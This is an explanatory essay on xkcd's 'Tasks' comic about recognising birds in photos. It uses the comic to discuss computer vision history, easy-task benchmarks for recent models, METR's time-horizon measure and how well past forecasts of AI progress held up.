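A better bird classifier would not help identify real sightings, because "bird" is the right label for a convincing picture of a bird. The question is where the picture came from, which makes it similar to the park task. The programmer in the comic would answer the park question from data saved with the photo, and a database of real sightings may likewise have to rely on records of how and where someone took the picture.

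### Easy pictures and hard proofs

Like the bird task, counting legs and telling left from right are easy for people. Two tests from late 2026 measure how well the newest models handle easy questions in general.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is the harder of the two tests for the models. It has 522 questions about photos and short videos that people can answer at a glance, although the answer is not directly visible. In one example from *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), a post by Elorian, the company that helped build the test, a striped flag flies against an open sky and the question is which way the wind is blowing. The wind is blowing towards the camera, but three leading models each answered "from right to left" on all three attempts. People got 93.1% of the questions right, and the best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%.

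Guo and colleagues also sorted 8,573 of the models' wrong answers by cause. In 53%, the model misjudged something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faced. In another 41%, it drew the wrong conclusion about something not visible, such as an earlier event or a person's motive. Faulty logic accounted for only 5%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 plainer questions, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a group counted as passed only if the model got all four variants right on all four attempts, the average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

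The drop is smaller than it would be if mistakes were random. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, would get sixteen in a row right only about 61% of the time. The errors must therefore cluster in particular groups of questions. Yet the top five models solved every variant at least once in four attempts, so they were able to solve them all, but not consistently.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, though that share depends partly on how many of the questions involve pictures. Extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, which is a more telling result.

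Kelly and colleagues contrast these failures with what AI has done in mathematics. They cite computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, in the proof-checking language Lean. A model that can contribute to such work may still miscount mugs, which is the kind of contrast Moravec described in 1988. Today's best models still make mistakes more often in seeing than in reasoning, but the gap has narrowed a great deal since then. They usually count the mugs correctly, and they routinely name a bird in a clear photo.

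Even that needs care, because Narayanan's objection about selected tasks applies to both tests. Guo and colleagues kept only questions that any attentive adult could answer. Kelly and colleagues went further and built their exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Neither test can therefore show how common such failures are. The breakdown of errors is better evidence for Moravec, since neither group chose its questions to make the models fail at seeing rather than at logic. But Guo and colleagues excluded questions that need calculation or expert knowledge, so the models had fewer chances to make reasoning errors.

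## What does the comic show about the speed of AI progress?

People cite the comic to show that AI progress is startlingly fast, that Munroe's view of AI was out of date, that the programmer's estimate was about right, or that outsiders cannot tell easy problems from hard ones. Some of these claims conflict, and much of the conflict comes from people comparing different dates.

### Four readings of one joke

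In *Practical Deep Learning for Coders*, Howard tells students that the bird task went from "so impossible, it's a joke" to something a laptop can do in about two minutes. Willison's *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today* (2024) describes the same change as "PhD-level to trivially easy". In January 2024, as a reader of explain xkcd pointed out, Ars Technica wrote that the comic had come full circle with a pair of bird-identifying binoculars. The binoculars go well beyond the colleague's request, showing the animal's name in the view within about five seconds of the user pressing a button. They can identify 9,000 species of birds and other wildlife and cost at least €4,600, according to The Next Web's *These AI binoculars just made birdwatching a whole lot easier* (2024).

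The comic does support Howard in one respect, because it is decent evidence of what technical people outside computer vision expected in 2014. The joke works only if readers already believe that the task is very hard, and many of xkcd's readers are programmers.

Computer vision specialists knew the bird task was easier than the comic suggested. Flickr wrote that it "already had the technology in place" when the comic appeared. Three days after publication, a reader of explain xkcd mentioned Birdsnap, an app from Columbia University that already solved part of the problem. In October 2014 a software blog, a9t9's *Kid, how have you grown?*, called the bird task "a solved problem - including the species" and remarked that xkcd seemed not to know about large neural networks. That year's ImageNet results were available by then, and in them the best program got 6.7% of the photos wrong and a person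 got 5.1% wrong. "Solved" was fair for a clear photo of one bird, but the claim about species was too strong because the contest's labels covered only dozens of kinds of bird.

Others defend the programmer's estimate. According to explain xkcd, recognising birds became easy because many groups had put teams of computer scientists on computer vision for years. Flickr said that its own bird detector had taken "less than 5 years to build" and still had room for improvement. Howard's lesson includes an example of what such work used to involve. In a well-known Stanford project from 2012, mathematicians, computer scientists and pathologists spent years designing thousands of features by hand so that a program could predict from microscope images whether breast cancer patients would survive for five years. Howard asked the senior author, Daphne Koller, why the team had not used deep learning, and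 she replied that it wasn't really on the radar. A programmer who planned to recognise birds the same way would have been sensible to ask for a team and several years.

Willison thinks the comic's main point "still very much stands", because it takes a lot of experience to tell easy software problems from hard ones. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Xkcd 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today* explained this difficulty by saying that people judge computers as they would judge a person. A child who can do arithmetic can also speak, so people expect the same of a computer that does arithmetic.

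Willison adds that language models have made the problem worse, because it is hard to guess what they will do reliably. His example in 2024 was that they were "terrible at maths". According to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. Willison's general point still holds, but his example went out of date almost as fast as Munroe's example of identifying a bird in a photo.

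### How the starting date sets the speed

Each interval below ends on 20 October 2014, when Flickr launched its site.

| Starting point | Time until Flickr's site | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|
| July 1966, Papert's plan for the MIT summer project | 48 years and 3 months | Researchers invented and refined computer vision |
| 2010, the first ImageNet contest | About 4 years | Teams competed on a very large set of labelled photos |
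| 2012, a neural network wins that contest | About 2 years | Companies adopted a method that they knew worked |
| 24 September 2014, the comic | 26 days | Flickr built a website around a network it already had |

The longest interval is nearly 700 times the shortest, although both end with the same event. The 26-day interval is almost useless for measuring research, because the research was already over. The 48-year interval is too long, because Papert's group was working on balls and bricks, and for most of that time nobody had the computers or labelled photos that the eventual solution needed.

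The programmer's estimate of five years would have been exactly right in October 2009, the year before the first ImageNet contest, and her answer describes the problem fairly well as it looked then. By October 2014 it was out of date, mainly because of progress since 2012.

How long the problem took to solve also depends on what counts as solving it. Flickr had a vision team, so its site does not show when the task became easy for everyone else. One reader of explain xkcd noted in 2016 that Google had begun offering image recognition as a service a little less than two years after the comic. Another wrote that it took about five years before a programmer could do the task without a research team. Howard's laptop demonstration came in 2022.

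Howard also dates the comic to the end of 2015, about 15 months too late, which makes the change look faster than it was. Howard calls the task "nearly impossible" at that point, but Flickr's site had already been open to the public for a year.

Progress in recognizing birds was too uneven for an average speed to describe it well. On the photos from the 2007 PASCAL VOC contest, years of work on hand-designed features raised the best bird score by about 9 points, and the switch to a pretrained network then added about 19. Someone extending the earlier trend in 2012 would have forecast slow progress, while extending the later jump would soon have given impossible scores above 100%.

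### What the programmer meant by "five years"

The "five years" may not have been meant as a forecast, though as one it was badly wrong. Munroe's caption calls the harder task "virtually impossible", and the hover text describes half a century of unfinished work. Neither fits a job that someone seriously expects to finish by 2019. On the day the comic came out, a reader of explain xkcd asked whether another xkcd comic had used five years of work to mean "might take forever". Others suggested *Researcher Translation*, number 678, and the site now cites it when warning that the programmer's estimate may be too optimistic. In 2016 another reader recalled a rule for correcting specialists' estimates by multiplying by four and moving up to the next unit of time, which would turn five years into twenty decades.

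The programmer asks for a research team as well as time, so she is estimating how long her own team would take, given what she knows. Flickr's success shows that she didn't need her own team, but not that such a team would have finished sooner than she estimated.

The programmer probably means "this is research, and I can't promise a result". She can estimate the park task because programmers have done similar jobs many times. Nobody she knows of has done the bird task, so she has no basis for choosing five years over three or thirty. If so, there is little point in measuring how far off her number was. It is more useful to check the caption, because "virtually impossible" is a claim about the task itself, and by September 2014 it was false.

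### Work that other people had already done

The park task is easy only because other people made satellites and maps, and the bird task is easy only because other people made pretrained models. In 1966 the Global Positioning System did not exist, so the park task would have needed a research programme too. When Munroe's programmer compares the two tasks, she knows about the infrastructure for the park task, but the infrastructure for the bird task had only just appeared.

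Infrastructure makes a task easy all at once. When researchers put a trained network online, an app developer could do the bird task in days instead of years, but the research behind that network had taken decades. A sudden change for users can therefore follow slow work by researchers, and the date a task becomes easy is little help in predicting how quickly the next one will.

A programmer also needs access to the infrastructure. Willison describes someone who complained that they couldn't use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to build a small app that analysed images, although Claude itself could analyse them. A security setting stopped such apps from sending requests to the model. Infrastructure built for one task can sometimes help with another. The birdwatching binoculars contain a satellite receiver because the user's location helps narrow down the possible species.

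### Predictions that were too fast

The comic became famous as a story about AI because researchers solved its example of a hard problem so soon. If Munroe had chosen a task that is still hard, few people would now cite the comic as evidence. It is a poor guide to how often sceptics are wrong, because people tend to share the cases where sceptics were wrong.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, erred in the opposite direction in 2016 when he predicted that AI would make radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, obsolete by 2021. His prediction concerned much the same technology as the bird task and allowed the same five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores public predictions, marks it as missed. Bolt's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (September 2026) reports that Hinton has admitted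 the mistake. It also concludes that AI raises productivity without eliminating jobs, but one profession is not enough to show that. The case does show the difference between a task and a job. Deciding whether a scan shows a tumour resembles deciding whether a photo shows a bird, but radiologists also choose which scans to take and advise other doctors.

By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its 12 predictions, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions is a tiny sample, and the site picks "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be the boldest. The sample therefore probably leans toward overestimates of AI progress, the opposite of the comic's bias.

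### Forecasts with dates and numbers

A fairer test would use forecasts that people wrote down in advance, with numbers and dates, and would count all of them, right or wrong. Todd compared several sets of such forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger would score many such predictions as misses, because it gives a prediction that comes true a year late the same mark as one that never comes true.

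Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters but still underestimated it. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. The largest error came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that estimate, though formal validation of the result could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

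Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there hasn't been one.

This is much better evidence about speed than the comic, but it leans towards showing that people underestimated the speed of progress. A forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved too slow as soon as AI passes the predicted score, but it can't be proved too fast until the year is over. In October 2026 Todd could therefore count the forecasts that had already proved too slow, but not all those that would prove too fast. One of Todd's own predictions, that leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, looked too high but was still open. The imbalance is greater for a date like 2054. The choice of questions adds to it, because many concern mathematics and programming, where AI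 has improved fastest.

One detailed forecast did overestimate the speed of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described AI progress step by step up to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who belong to the same organisation, found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026. Todd puts it at 70% to 90% and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. But even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

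### Timing people instead of research

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by how long tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled contractors attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t. The curve can be written as

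p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If b is 1, the model succeeds on two thirds of tasks of length h/2 and one third of tasks of length 2h. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task rather than the model's working time, and models usually finish much faster than people do.

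When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Even with a purpose-built measure, the speed depends on the starting date. The length grows by a factor of about 3.3 in a year at the earlier rate and about ten at the recent one.

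The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such errors are possible because few people have done the longest tasks. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Most of the human times in the November update are estimates too.

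Each doubling also does not represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The figures are much lower for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real research tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's results were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. This gap is evidence against the extrapolations more than against METR, which warns that its tasks are tidier than real work and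 that its contractors lack the background knowledge of a regular employee.

METR's scale, which rates a task by how long it takes a person, would not work for the bird task. A person needs about a second to see that a photo shows a bird, so the task would rank among the easiest, yet computers could not do it reliably for decades. Human time works as a measure of difficulty only among tasks of a similar kind. When METR (2026) applied its method to computer tasks that depend on looking at the screen, the time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because the models had poor vision.

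METR times people doing tasks they already know how to do, whereas the programmer in the comic was estimating how long it would take to invent a method. In the November update, the task closest to hers was to design new AI tests for METR's researchers to use. The researchers found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

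AI has done far better at inventing proofs than at inventing tests, perhaps because a proof is easier to check than the value of a new test. By that standard, the bird task would have been a good problem for an AI, because anyone with labelled photos could check whether a program worked, even though nobody could write down the rules for recognising a bird.
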